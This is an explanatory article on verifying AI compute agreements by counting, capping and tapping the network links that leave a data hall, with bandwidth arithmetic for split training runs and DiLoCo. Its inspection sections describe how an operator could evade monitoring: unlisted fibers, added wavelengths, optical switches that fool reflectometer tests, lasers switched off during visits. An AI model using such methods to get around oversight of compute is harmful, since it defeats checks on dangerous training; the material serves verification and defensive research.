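# Monitoring and capping the data links that leave a sealed AI data hall

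## What boundary controls on a data hall are meant to stop

Boundary controls on an AI data hall count, limit and inspect the connections that carry data into or out of a building full of AI chips. Researchers have proposed them as a form of verification, which means checking that another party to an agreement is keeping to it. These agreements would restrict the training of very large AI models, and the parties could be a regulator and a company, or two rival states. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya plans for the hardest version, in which each side is a government acting together with all of its domestic companies.

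A data hall here is a room or building of AI servers that inspectors treat as one unit, with a physical boundary that people, equipment and cables cross only at known points. The operator (called the "prover" in many papers) runs the hall and has to show compliance, which the verifier checks. Chips are declared compute if the operator has reported them to the verifier, and undeclared otherwise.

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a sealed data hall holds the number of chips its operator declared, and have put cameras on the doors. The hall serves customers, so optical fiber runs out of it. One fiber leads through an ordinary exchange to a warehouse the inspectors don't know about, where the operator keeps several thousand more chips. The operator can now use both sites together to train a larger model than either could alone, even though the inspectors' count of the chips in the hall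 is still correct.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend that verifiers track chips first and buildings second, because distributed training will let many data centers act as one. They think groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. Harack, Trager and colleagues go further in *Verification for International AI Governance*, making the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across several sites will be almost as efficient as training at one.

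### What two sites have to exchange

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer applies to text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training sets these numbers. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and compute a gradient for each parameter, which indicates in which direction and how strongly to adjust it. They then adjust the parameters and move on to the next batch. Each round is called a step. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took close to a million steps, based on the figures Scher and Thiergart use (15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million). Inference is the use of a trained model to produce new tokens from input tokens, with the parameters held fixed.

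A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread each copy over a pod, a small group of chips with fast links among themselves. For most of the Llama run, a pod had 128 chips. To train faster, developers run many copies side by side and give each a different share of the batch, which is called data-parallel training. The copies have to synchronize at the end of each step, so the pods exchange their gradients, average them, and all apply the same adjustment. A copy that skips the exchange learns only from its own share of the text, and its parameters drift away from those of the others. Without these exchanges, the operator eventually has many separate models, each with a fraction of the training, instead of one model with all of it. Low-communication methods, the best known of which is DiLoCo, let copies train alone for many steps between exchanges, so the value of a bandwidth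 limit depends largely on how well these methods work.

Copies that only do inference have nothing to synchronize, because each answers its own users and its answers do not depend on the other copies.

The reference hall is a hypothetical data hall with 200,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100. It draws around 200 megawatts continuously, based on the figure in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 such chips. Its model has 671 billion parameters, the same size as DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the same model to compare training traffic with inference traffic. In a common 16-bit number format, each gradient takes two bytes, so a full set takes 1.342 terabytes. In plain data-parallel training, each copy of the model sends that much and receives the same amount at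 every step. The paper takes ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for the length of a step.

Files and models are measured in bytes, while engineers usually state link speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, and GB means gigabytes while Gb means gigabits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a 100 Gb/s link as typical at the edge of a data center. Such a link carries 12.5 GB/s and would need 107 seconds to pass one set of the reference model's gradients in one direction.

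The location of the exchange also matters. Traffic between machines inside the hall is internal ("east-west" to network engineers), and any channel that carries data between the hall and the outside is a boundary link ("north-south"). When all copies of a model sit in one hall, they synchronize over the internal network. *How to Catch a GPU* considers whether an intelligence service could recognize a training run by monitoring a facility's outside connections, and concludes that this is unlikely to work because the gradient exchange is not visible there. The traffic that does cross the boundary, such as datasets, software updates and saved copies of the model, is modest and intermittent, and an operator who wants to hide can remove even that signature.

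Once the run is split between two sites, the sites have to synchronize across the boundary. The verifier can limit and monitor this traffic by listing the boundary links, enforcing a cap on the data they may carry per second or per hour, and attaching taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic for later checking.

### Three purposes for the same cables

Authors propose limiting or monitoring a data center's network for three purposes: to stop declared and undeclared chips from carrying out a joint run, to prove that no training takes place inside the hall at all, and to keep thieves from copying a model's weights. The literature often discusses these purposes together because the controls for all three rely on gradients and weights being far bulkier than the text that users send and receive. But the three purposes require different equipment in different places, and a limit that is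 adequate for one can be useless for another.

The verifier has to go inside a hall to prove that it does no training. Scher and Thiergart would divide the chips into pods with only very slow connections between them, so that each pod can serve users but the pods cannot synchronize efficiently. The limits that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested are also internal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) takes a different approach, searching a facility's power draw for the regular pattern that synchronous training steps leave. The study used synthetic data because real facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Its method does not cover a run that abandons regular steps or repeats them at frequencies outside the range searched.

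Controls at the outer boundary do protect against theft, which is the only purpose for which a company already limits outgoing data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that such limits are part of Anthropic's "ASL-3" security measures. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, to protect models from the most capable states.

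Preventing weight theft requires a much stricter bandwidth limit than discouraging joint training. Scher and Thiergart point out that a limit that makes a gradient transfer take ten hours may be enough to discourage distributed training, but one that lets someone steal the weights in ten hours has failed. For the reference model, a ten-hour transfer corresponds to about 37 MB/s, or 300 Mb/s. At that rate, two sites synchronizing in the standard way would need a ten-hour exchange after every ten seconds of computing, while a thief would need only one ten-hour transfer. Theft requires only outgoing capacity, but a joint run needs to send gradients out and receive averaged adjustments back, so a verifier has reason to limit traffic in both directions.

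Boundary controls are meant to stop a hall from joining a training run with chips outside it, and they do not restrict what the hall computes by itself. An operator with 200,000 chips behind a perfectly sealed boundary can still train a large model on them without any gradients crossing it. Cankaya and colleagues say that their design for a boundary tap does not directly prevent covert work in the hall. They intend the tap to make it infeasible to bring the results out through the tapped wires, and they place finding undeclared chips elsewhere outside its scope.

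### What a large hall adds to a small hidden site

The value of the control depends on how many chips the operator has hidden, which nobody knows. One working assumption is that a developer could keep about 5% of its compute in secret data centers. It rests on a loose analogy with arms control. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden stocks of tanks, warheads and similar arms had a median error of about 15%, and AI chips are probably easier to account for than missiles. The 5% is a guess about how much intelligence agencies can detect, so a verifier with poor sources in the country concerned should assume more.

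If the operator has declared only the reference hall, a hidden share of 5% is about 10,500 chips. Whether those chips could be used to break a rule on training depends on the rule's threshold. Thresholds are usually set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train with more than 10^26. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter and would ban training above 10^24.

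The table below shows how long a hidden site would need to reach the two legal thresholds. The times are based on Scher and Thiergart's assumption that an H100 achieves 400 trillion operations per second in training, and on the assumption, which favors the evader, that the link between the sites does not reduce efficiency.

| Hidden share of all compute | Hidden chips | 10^25 FLOP, hidden site alone | 10^26 FLOP, hidden site alone | 10^26 FLOP, hidden site and hall together |
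|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 143 days | 3.9 years | 14 days |
| 5% | 10,500 | 27 days | 275 days | 14 days |
| 15% | 35,300 | 8 days | 82 days | 12 days |

If 5% of the chips are hidden, access to the hall makes the hidden site twenty times as fast and cuts the time for a 10^26 FLOP run from nine months to two weeks. But the site's 10,500 chips could exceed a 10^24 FLOP limit on their own in less than three days, and no control on the hall's cables could prevent that. Over a full year, the site could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP alone and 2.7 × 10^27 with the hall. For an agreement that has to hold for a year, boundary controls therefore matter for runs between those two figures. Preventing smaller runs depends on finding the hidden chips.

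The hidden chips don't have to be in one building either. Rahman's simulator models training over ordinary 100 Mb/s internet connections, with at most 16 H100-equivalents per site and two years to finish. The cheapest configuration for 10^25 FLOP has 34 such sites and costs about $31 million. For 10^26 FLOP, it needs 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, roughly 120 times the money for ten times the computation, because efficiency falls as the number of copies grows. The cost rises much less steeply if the evader can use larger sites. The steep rise with small sites suggests that a secret link to a large declared hall would appeal to an evader aiming for the top of this range.

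An obvious objection is that the hall's operator would have little reason to use the warehouse. The hall does nearly all the computation, so the last column of the table barely changes from row to row. The hall could reach 10^26 FLOP by itself in 14.5 days.

A boundary control makes sense only alongside another restriction on the hall. For example, an agreement might limit how much compute any one site may hold. Operators could defeat that limit by splitting a training run across several permitted sites, or between a permitted site and a hidden one. Alternatively, the agreement might allow the hall to do only inference, and the verifier would rerun a sample of its declared work on trusted machines. The operator then has a motive to move the incriminating part of the job elsewhere. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, is well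 suited to being split this way. Producing the attempts is itself inference, so it could stay in the hall while a hidden site computes the updates.

### From the "fixed set" to the first prototypes

The idea of governing AI chips through their connections came out of export control. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which describes technical features that might justify exempting some chips from US export restrictions. One of these was the "fixed set", a small group of chips that are tightly linked to each other but hard to network with other chips.

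Later that year, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed a "networking limit" alongside a limit on computing capacity as something an international agreement could set for data centers, and counted a breach of either as a violation to detect. In Scher and Thiergart's version of the fixed set, special networking equipment imposes the limit on chips already in use, rather than at the factory, and inspectors and security cameras confirm that it stays in place. This also makes the measure easy to reverse. They see some advantage in that, because governments may sign more readily if they can withdraw, but they concede that a change in domestic politics could quickly undo the arrangement.

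Two long reports from July 2025 included network monitoring in wider verification schemes. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists network taps as one of six layers of verification. The other five are security features in the chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The report also separates accounting for the use of known data centers from establishing that nobody has hidden ones, two tasks that are mixed together in the case of the secret fiber.

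Harack and colleagues introduced the term "digital perimeter" for a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. An operator could build one by cutting the hall off from all remote communication, recording all network traffic in a form the verifier can check later, forcing everything that crosses the boundary through encryption to which both sides hold keys, or combining the last two methods. They caution that a verifier who can inspect all the data that passes still does not know its full meaning, and that an operator might hide information in details that look like noise. This caution applies to every proposal of this kind. For high certainty, they would use a perimeter only alongside other mechanisms.

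Hardware followed on a small scale. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their bandwidth monitor on two servers with four chips in total. They mention physical taps built by two other groups, Ulyssean and Amodo. Amodo also made a device that limits the bandwidth of single server trays. Cankaya and colleagues have specified a gateway for a whole data center, and expect a demonstration unit to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

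As of December 2026, no state, treaty or company is known to have adopted a count, cap or tap of a data hall's links to verify an AI agreement. The thresholds in European and Californian law impose duties based on the computation used in a training run and do not regulate a hall's cables. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data protect its own models and give outsiders no assurance about training. The United Nations has reached the stage of scientific advice, and its *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which binds no government, lists the size and speed of computing resources among the things a verification system could attest to. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a research institute's proposal, and Cankaya published the 2026 system design so that security and engineering specialists would point out its mistakes. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers, including taps, to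 remain open to circumvention without substantial further research and investment.

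## Finding and counting every link that leaves the hall

A verifier can cap or tap only the cables it knows about, so it first needs an inventory of boundary links. Owners of large networks do not always have one. In November 2007 the US government announced the Trusted Internet Connections Initiative, a program to cut the number of links between its agencies' networks and the outside. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists an inventory of external connections first among the program's requirements. The agencies had more than 4,300 connections in January 2008 and 2,758 at the start of May, according to Nextgov's *Agencies make dent in external IT network connections* (2008). In 2015 TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax agency, still had to recommend that the agency identify all its external links, keep them in one inventory and repeat the search every year (*Improvements Are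 Needed to Ensure That External Interconnections Are Identified*, 2015). The operator of a data hall might have a reason to hide links from a verifier, while these agencies had no obvious reason to hide theirs from their own auditors.

### The inventory as a procedure

For an AI data hall, the inventory would have six steps.

1. Fix the boundary. The inspector and the operator agree on a line around the hall and mark every wall, floor, roof and duct it crosses. Cankaya and colleagues place the network boundary at the router that connects the data center to the operator's wide-area network, and they treat the operator's own sites elsewhere as outside. A hall in a shared building needs a tighter line, because that router may serve other rooms too.

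2. Obtain the operator's list of links. Each entry gives the cable, its entry point, the panel and port at both ends, the attached equipment and the purpose. The inspector compares the list with building drawings and the carriers' contracts.

3. Walk the cable entries. Cables usually arrive through underground ducts and run to a meet-me room, where telecom carriers connect to the building's tenants. The inspector counts ducts, cables and strands, and also checks the roof and the plant rooms. This is easiest before the walls are closed. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear inspectors, who visit facilities during construction to rule out hidden rooms and piping. They propose similar visits to look for rooms that could hold undeclared chips, and an inspector on such a visit could look for extra ducts as well.

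4. Trace each fiber to both ends. The inner end should be a particular port on a particular machine. The outer end may be in a carrier's exchange many kilometers away, which the inspector can check only by visiting or by trusting the carrier's records. If the operator's government is acting together with all its domestic companies, those records are weak evidence.

5. Disconnect or seal unused links. A US Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer (2026) requires staff to disable certain lines of the department's secret-level network at the end of each working day. They may do this only by unplugging the transmission cable in the secured room where the circuit arrives.

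6. Watch for changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In his system draft, Cankaya would therefore have the verifier continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cabling of its own taps and sensors, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would check other components at random.

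### Kinds of boundary link

The fibers that carry customer traffic are the easiest to list. The table below also includes links that serve the building or its maintenance staff, and shows how long each link would take to carry one set of the reference model's gradients (1.342 terabytes) in one direction. The speeds are illustrative. The cellular figure is Scher and Thiergart's for a 5G phone, and the dark-fiber figure is based on a trial described in the next part.

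| Link | Ordinary purpose | Example speed | Time for one set of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier fiber | Customer traffic over a telecom company's equipment | 100 Gb/s | 107 seconds |
| Leased dark fiber | Bare strands that the operator lights with its own equipment | 96 Tb/s | 0.11 seconds |
| Link to another building on the campus | Shared storage and backups | 400 Gb/s | 27 seconds |
| Out-of-band management line | Reaching servers when the main network fails | 1 Gb/s | 3 hours |
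| Building-control or power-monitoring network | Cooling, alarms and meters | 100 Mb/s | 30 hours |
| Cellular or other radio | Backup access, phones, wireless sensors | 500 Mb/s | 6 hours |
| Free-space optics | A laser beam between roofs or windows | 10 Gb/s | 18 minutes |
| Storage media carried by hand | Repairs, deliveries, backups | One 2-terabyte drive | The journey plus copying |

An inspector should not dismiss slow management or building-control lines, because if one runs over fiber, the operator can make it thousands of times faster by changing the equipment at its ends. Scher and Thiergart also worry that a hidden radio at 5G speed could be enough to bring a pod into a distributed training run. They suggest putting pods in Faraday cages, which are metal enclosures that block radio signals.

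Management lines are easy to leave out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitor covers only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server. A full version would have to cover every physical network card and the management networks. The network diagrams in Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* omit out-of-band management for simplicity. Cankaya also warns that AI data centers have no standard layout and that some run several kinds of traffic through shared switches. Physically separate networks leave fewer paths to cover, and a wire's location is stronger evidence of its use than the addresses in its traffic.

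A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and holds a full set of gradients. Someone who carries out one set a day moves an average of 124 Mb/s without using a cable. The verifier therefore needs rules for bags, deliveries and broken servers that leave for repair.

### Why the number of fibers does not give their capacity

A laser signal occupies a narrow range of wavelengths, in effect one color. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colors down the same strand of fiber. Filters combine the colors at one end and separate them at the other. Each color carries its own stream of data, so the capacity of a strand depends mostly on the equipment attached to it.

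The current record for a standard fiber is 450 Tb/s, reported in *450 Tb/s Transmission Over a Metropolitan Link Using Legacy Optical Fiber* (2026). NICT, a Japanese research institute, and its partners sent 1,273 wavelengths over 39 kilometers of fiber already installed in London. They estimated the rate from the received signal, assuming ideal error correction. They also needed special amplifiers to use 42.4 terahertz of spectrum, while conventional commercial systems use up to about 10 terahertz.

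Equipment closer to commercial use carries less, but still tens of terabits per second. Lightwave's *ZTE* (2026) describes a trial on Türk Telekom's live network in Istanbul that carried 60 channels of 1.6 Tb/s each, or 96 Tb/s, over 170 kilometers without regenerating the signal. Digitalisation World's *Zayo achieves record-breaking 1 Tb/s transmission* gives 32 Tb/s for a 1,391-kilometer route in the western United States, or 64 Tb/s with a second band of wavelengths.

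A fiber pair has one strand for each direction. Cankaya estimates that the reference hall would have about 600 Gb/s of text traffic if it served customers at full capacity, which is less than 1% of what one pair could carry at the Istanbul rate. One pair could also carry the 60 Tb/s that Cankaya uses as a precaution, which is a hundred times the estimate.

The same pair could also support a hidden training run. If the hall and a hidden site each average their own gradients before exchanging them, each must send the other one set per ten-second step. This takes about 1.1 Tb/s each way, which one of the 60 channels can carry. According to Converge Digest, AT&T has sent 1.6 Tb/s on a single wavelength over 296 kilometers of its existing fiber, where the usual rate is 400 Gb/s. The operator could add a wavelength to a fiber that the inspector has already counted, without laying new cable.

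The inventory therefore has to include the transceivers (the modules that turn electrical signals into light), the wavelength filters and the amplifiers. This equipment is becoming harder to spot. IEEE ComSoc's *Optical Transport Market +24% in Q3 2026 due to Hyperscaler Cloud Demand* reports that operators now plug long-distance transceivers directly into their routers and no longer need separate shelves for them. A technician can swap such a module in seconds, so an inspector would have to record the model, serial number and wavelength setting at every port and treat any swap as a change to the boundary.

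### Instruments and their blind spots

Technicians trace fibers with an optical time-domain reflectometer, which sends short pulses of light into one end and times the faint light the glass scatters back. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers per second in glass, so an echo that returns after 10 microseconds comes from a point one kilometer away. On a plot of echo strength against distance, splices appear as steps, connectors as spikes, and the far end as a drop into noise. If the operator's drawing shows a spare strand ending at a panel 40 meters away but the trace continues for 12 kilometers, the inspector has found an undeclared route.

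The instrument has several weaknesses. After a strong reflection from a connector, it cannot detect anything for the next few meters, so it can miss a short branch beside a panel. The trace normally stops at the first piece of active equipment and does not show what lies beyond. An operator could install an optical switch that connects the strand to a harmless stub during tests. The inspector also needs a fiber end to plug into, so the method cannot find an undisclosed strand.

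An inspector can check whether a supposedly dark strand is carrying light by using a clip-on detector, which bends the fiber slightly and picks up the light that leaks out. The operator can defeat this by switching the laser off during the visit. Some fibers also leak very little when bent, and a detector responds only to certain wavelengths. One built for the usual long-distance bands, from 1,530 to 1,625 nanometers, would miss most of the spectrum in the London experiment, which used wavelengths from 1,264 nanometers up. A permanent sensor solves the timing problem, but unplugging the strand and capping both ends is a stronger measure.

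Cameras cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the supply chain for network equipment, because someone could tamper with an approved slow cable to make it faster. Cameras would not reveal a fiber that builders laid under the floor years earlier. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey of ways around network taps, notes that optical fiber is less than a millimeter thick and fits inside almost any solid object. One suggested defense is a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if anyone drills up from below. Another is to let the cooling water fall through open air into a transparent tank, so that nobody can run a cable through the pipe.

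Seals on patch panels, the boards where technicians join cables, show whether anyone has opened the panels. The Defense Department checklist shows how much detail this requires. Lock boxes fail if they have exposed hinges or hasps that come off without force, and electrical boxes fail if they have prepunched cable holes, even if the punched pieces are still in place. For the verifier's own devices, MIRI suggests clear resin filled with reflective particles in a recorded pattern, which exposes tampering after manufacture but not during it. A seal also can't reveal a fiber that bypasses the panel. In his system draft, Cankaya does not rely on seals alone and expects verifiers will need to physically guard the hardware for the foreseeable future.

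Radio surveys are used to find transmitters. The US government already uses technical sweeps for its most sensitive rooms, and ODNI's *SCIF Fixed Facility Checklist* records whether a sweep took place and whether staff corrected the deficiencies. A sweep will miss a transmitter that is off at the time, so Cankaya would install permanent sensors that send the verifier only an alarm. Radio surveys can't detect a laser beam leaving through a window, so someone also has to check the sight lines from the building.

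Undeclared network parts may also be inside the servers. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* calls for opening the servers at least once to look for them, particularly wireless ones. MIRI adds X-rays, which inspectors can compare with those of a known-good part, and destructive teardowns of a few samples. The MIRI author is unsure whether teardowns would favor the inspector or a state that hides hardware well.

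Sampling works much better against widespread modifications than against a single one. If a share p of the servers contains a hidden part and inspection never misses it, a random sample of n servers reveals it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The reference hall would have 25,000 servers with eight chips each. If 1% of them contain a hidden radio, opening about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. The same chance requires opening about 6,500 servers if only ten contain a radio, and 23,750 if only one does. An operator who wants to join two sites may need only one link out of the hall, so the inspector should check all the equipment that could provide one, starting with the routers and their transceivers, and sample the rest.

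### Undocumented links in secure places

In 2023 senior enlisted sailors secretly ran an internet connection on the USS Manchester, a US warship. The effort lasted months and included fixing a Starlink satellite dish to the outside of the ship, according to Navy Times (2024), which obtained the investigation records. Fortune (2024) reports that the sailors disguised the network as a printer. It broadcast a Wi-Fi signal, which cables and repeaters carried through the ship. Heise online's *Starlink antenna secretly mounted on US warship* reports that three ship-wide searches found nothing. A civilian came across the dish while installing other equipment. The sailors were amateurs using a commercial product, and their suspicious superiors were already looking for the network.

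A case at a Ukrainian nuclear plant shows why checking only the operator's own network may not be enough. UNIAN reported that in 2019 the country's security service found unauthorized computers there mining cryptocurrency over the internet, and seized a media converter and an optical fiber cable. A court said information about the plant's physical protection had leaked through the connection. The plant denied this, and said in a statement quoted by The Ukrainian Week's *Ukrainian nuclear plant demands worker pay for electricity stolen* that the equipment had no physical connection to its local network. If the plant was right, the computers had a separate link out of the building that a scan of the plant's network would not have revealed.

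Sometimes the person in charge orders the link. AP's *Hegseth had an unsecured internet line set up in his office* reports, citing people familiar with the line, that the US defense secretary requested it for his desk at the Pentagon. The public learned of the line because people talked about it, and whistleblower programs and staff interviews might expose a hidden link in the same way.

Organized searches have gaps too. In a 2026 audit, GAO examined how six US agencies searched for network equipment that the law bans. The agencies combined hardware inventories, network scans, purchase records and physical searches. The Defense Department found three banned devices connected to its network. GAO cautions that scans may miss parts of an agency's network, including classified parts. According to MeriTalk's account of the audit, the government has no single method for identifying banned equipment.

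### The effect of one missed fiber

An inventory that finds 90% of the links may provide almost no protection. Suppose the verifier finds nine of ten fibers and caps their combined traffic at 300 Mb/s, the rate at which sending one set of gradients takes ten hours. With the Istanbul equipment, the tenth fiber has 320,000 times that capacity. The operator can use it for the hidden exchange without tampering with the caps or taps, while all the declared traffic stays within the limit and matches its fingerprints.

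Evidence of the missed link would have to come from a source other than the taps. If the agreement allows only declared inference, one sign might be that the hall draws more power than its declared work can explain. If the agreement also allows the hall to train by itself, high power use would not be evidence of the link. Scher and colleagues say that power draw, heat and network bandwidth can give some clues from outside a data center. They compare this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors monitored former production sites without entering them.

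The hidden traffic also has to travel from the chips to the exit, and Cankaya's research note on taps recommends placing several along internal paths to detect unexpected routing. The verifier may also find the other site first. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a surprise inspection of one site may uncover evidence of the rest of the network, although encrypted tunnels and decoy traffic would make this harder.

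The designers of taps and caps mostly leave this problem to others. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring forces all traffic through their gateway, and say they do not try to solve the problem of keeping out secret communication devices through monitoring. In a research note, Cankaya lists "no bypass" as a requirement and considers a tap at the edge comprehensive only if the facility is "otherwise air-gapped", meaning it has no other connection to the outside. The note leaves the design of that containment out of scope, and its cost estimates exclude the physical security needed to stop anyone from routing around the taps. Lucid Computing proposes cameras, enclosures, spot inspections and measures against wireless links, but also leaves a complete analysis out of scope.

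MIRI's survey of ways around the taps does address containment, arguing that a state that wants to stay in the agreement cannot risk being caught even once, so inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to find every device. Deterrence helps most against schemes that need many hidden parts or repeated trips through the door, and less against a single fiber that builders laid before the inspectors arrived, because the operator has to conceal that work only once. The survey came out of a three-week research sprint, and its author expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design.

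## How much bandwidth a training run split between two sites needs

Unless the operator has an unlisted fiber, the two sites must exchange their training updates over links that the verifier can count and cap. The value of a cap therefore depends on how small and infrequent the updates can be without spoiling the model.

### One update per site

If each copy of the model in the reference hall used 128 chips, as in most of the Llama run, the hall would hold about 1,560 copies. Sending every copy's gradients through the boundary would take about 1,560 times the capacity one copy needs. The operator can avoid this by averaging in stages. The copies in the hall average their gradients over the internal network, the copies at the other site do the same, and the two sites exchange only the results.

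Suppose the hall's average gradient is g₁, computed from n₁ tokens, and the other site's is g₂, computed from n₂ tokens. After the exchange, each site works out

(n₁g₁ + n₂g₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Each site sends one number per parameter and a token count, whether it has 200 chips or 200,000. Combining what the sites send gives the same average, apart from rounding, that all the copies of the model would have produced in one building.

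A feasibility study by the research group Epoch AI, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, uses the same arrangement for a hypothetical run across 23 data centers. With more than two sites, each has to send somewhat more. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) gives the factor for M sites connected in a ring as 2(M − 1) ÷ M, which is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

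### The formula and the reference model

The average rate in each direction is

R = P × b ÷ (H × s)

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes sent per parameter, H the number of steps between synchronizations and s the length of a step in seconds. The result is in bytes per second.

The reference model has 671 billion parameters. Synchronizing it at every ten-second step with two bytes per parameter takes 134 GB/s (671 billion × 2 ÷ 10), or 1.07 Tb/s, in each direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin get about 260 GB/s for the same model because they add the two directions together. The table gives the rates for less frequent exchanges and fewer bytes per parameter, both for this model and for a hypothetical one with 6 trillion parameters.

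| Steps between synchronizations | Time between them | 671 billion, 16-bit | 671 billion, 4-bit | 6 trillion, 16-bit | 6 trillion, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 1.07 Tb/s | 268 Gb/s | 9.6 Tb/s | 2.4 Tb/s |
| 24 | 4 minutes | 45 Gb/s | 11 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 10.7 Gb/s | 2.7 Gb/s | 96 Gb/s | 24 Gb/s |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 2.1 Gb/s | 0.54 Gb/s | 19 Gb/s | 4.8 Gb/s |

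Exchanging 4-bit numbers every 500 steps cuts the rate by a factor of 2,000 from the top-left entry. A single 100 Gb/s link could carry less than a tenth of the ordinary exchange, but the reduced exchange would use less than 1% of the link's capacity.

The ten-second step is the least certain number in this calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the reference hall performs 8 × 10^19 operations per second. In ten seconds it can process about 200 million tokens if every token passes through all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's model. But that model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, put that part at 35 billion parameters, but point out that the sites still have to synchronize all 671 billion. With such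 a model, the hall would need a batch of 3.8 billion tokens to stay busy for ten seconds.

Real batches are much smaller than the table assumes. DeepSeek's largest was 63 million tokens, which the hall would finish in 0.17 seconds, so the sites would need sixty times the bandwidth in the table. The operator could use larger batches, but beyond a critical size they improve training very little. Epoch AI puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens for a training set of 2,000 trillion tokens, which is far larger than any known training set. Even with that batch, a step would take 2.9 seconds and the sites would need 3.5 times the bandwidth in the table. A verifier who relies on the table would therefore underestimate how much bandwidth the operator of a hall this large needs.

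A larger model does not always need a faster link. With the same chips and batch size, a model nine times as large takes nine times as long per step, so the link has more time to carry the extra data. The right-hand half of the table keeps the step at ten seconds, so the 6-trillion-parameter model there trains on more chips or uses smaller batches. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters all needed between 1 and 5 Gb/s with their best method.

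### What happens on a slower link

If the chips keep computing while an update is sent between the sites, each round takes as long as the computing or the transfer, whichever is longer. Let R be the link capacity at which the two take equal time. A link with capacity C then slows training by a factor of R ÷ C if C is less than R, and doesn't slow it otherwise. If the chips stop and wait for each transfer, training slows by a factor of 1 + R ÷ C.

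At the 300 Mb/s limit, sending one set of gradients takes ten hours, so synchronizing at every step would make training about 3,600 times slower. With 500 steps between exchanges, the run would take 7.2 times as long at 16 bits per parameter and 1.8 times as long at 4 bits. For the 6-trillion-parameter model, those multiples would be 64 and 16.

The operator can avoid this slowdown by synchronizing less often. The shortest interval the link can support, in steps, is P × b ÷ (C × s). At 300 Mb/s and 4 bits per parameter, this is about 900 steps for the reference model, or one exchange every two and a half hours. For the larger model it is 8,000 steps, or 22 hours, so a two-week run would have only 15 exchanges. A bandwidth cap therefore mainly limits how often the sites can synchronize. How much it hinders the operator depends on how much worse the model becomes as the interval grows.

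### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. One round with two sites goes as follows.

1. Both sites start from the same parameters and save a copy of them.

2. Each site trains for H steps on its own share of the text. At every step an inner optimizer, usually one called AdamW, turns the gradients into adjustments. It keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and these averages never leave the site.

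3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the saved ones. The result is a pseudo-gradient: the sites use it like a gradient, although it sums up the movement of H steps.

4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them. Nothing else has to cross the boundary.

5. Each site applies the average to the saved parameters with an outer optimizer. DiLoCo uses gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. Both sites end up with the same parameters and begin the next round.

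Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps it is 0.90 in the hall and 0.94 at the other site. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting the full 0.08 would give 0.92, the plain average of the two sites' values. With the outer learning rate of 0.4 that Douillard and colleagues use, the outer optimizer subtracts only 0.032, plus more if earlier rounds moved the parameter in the same direction. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo team, momentum produced a much better model than plain averaging in the original DiLoCo experiments.

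The 500-step interval in the worked example comes from the 2023 DiLoCo work, which is now dated. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of more than 100 papers, reports that DiLoCo's inventors trained with up to 500 local steps between synchronizations and found only a small drop in performance.

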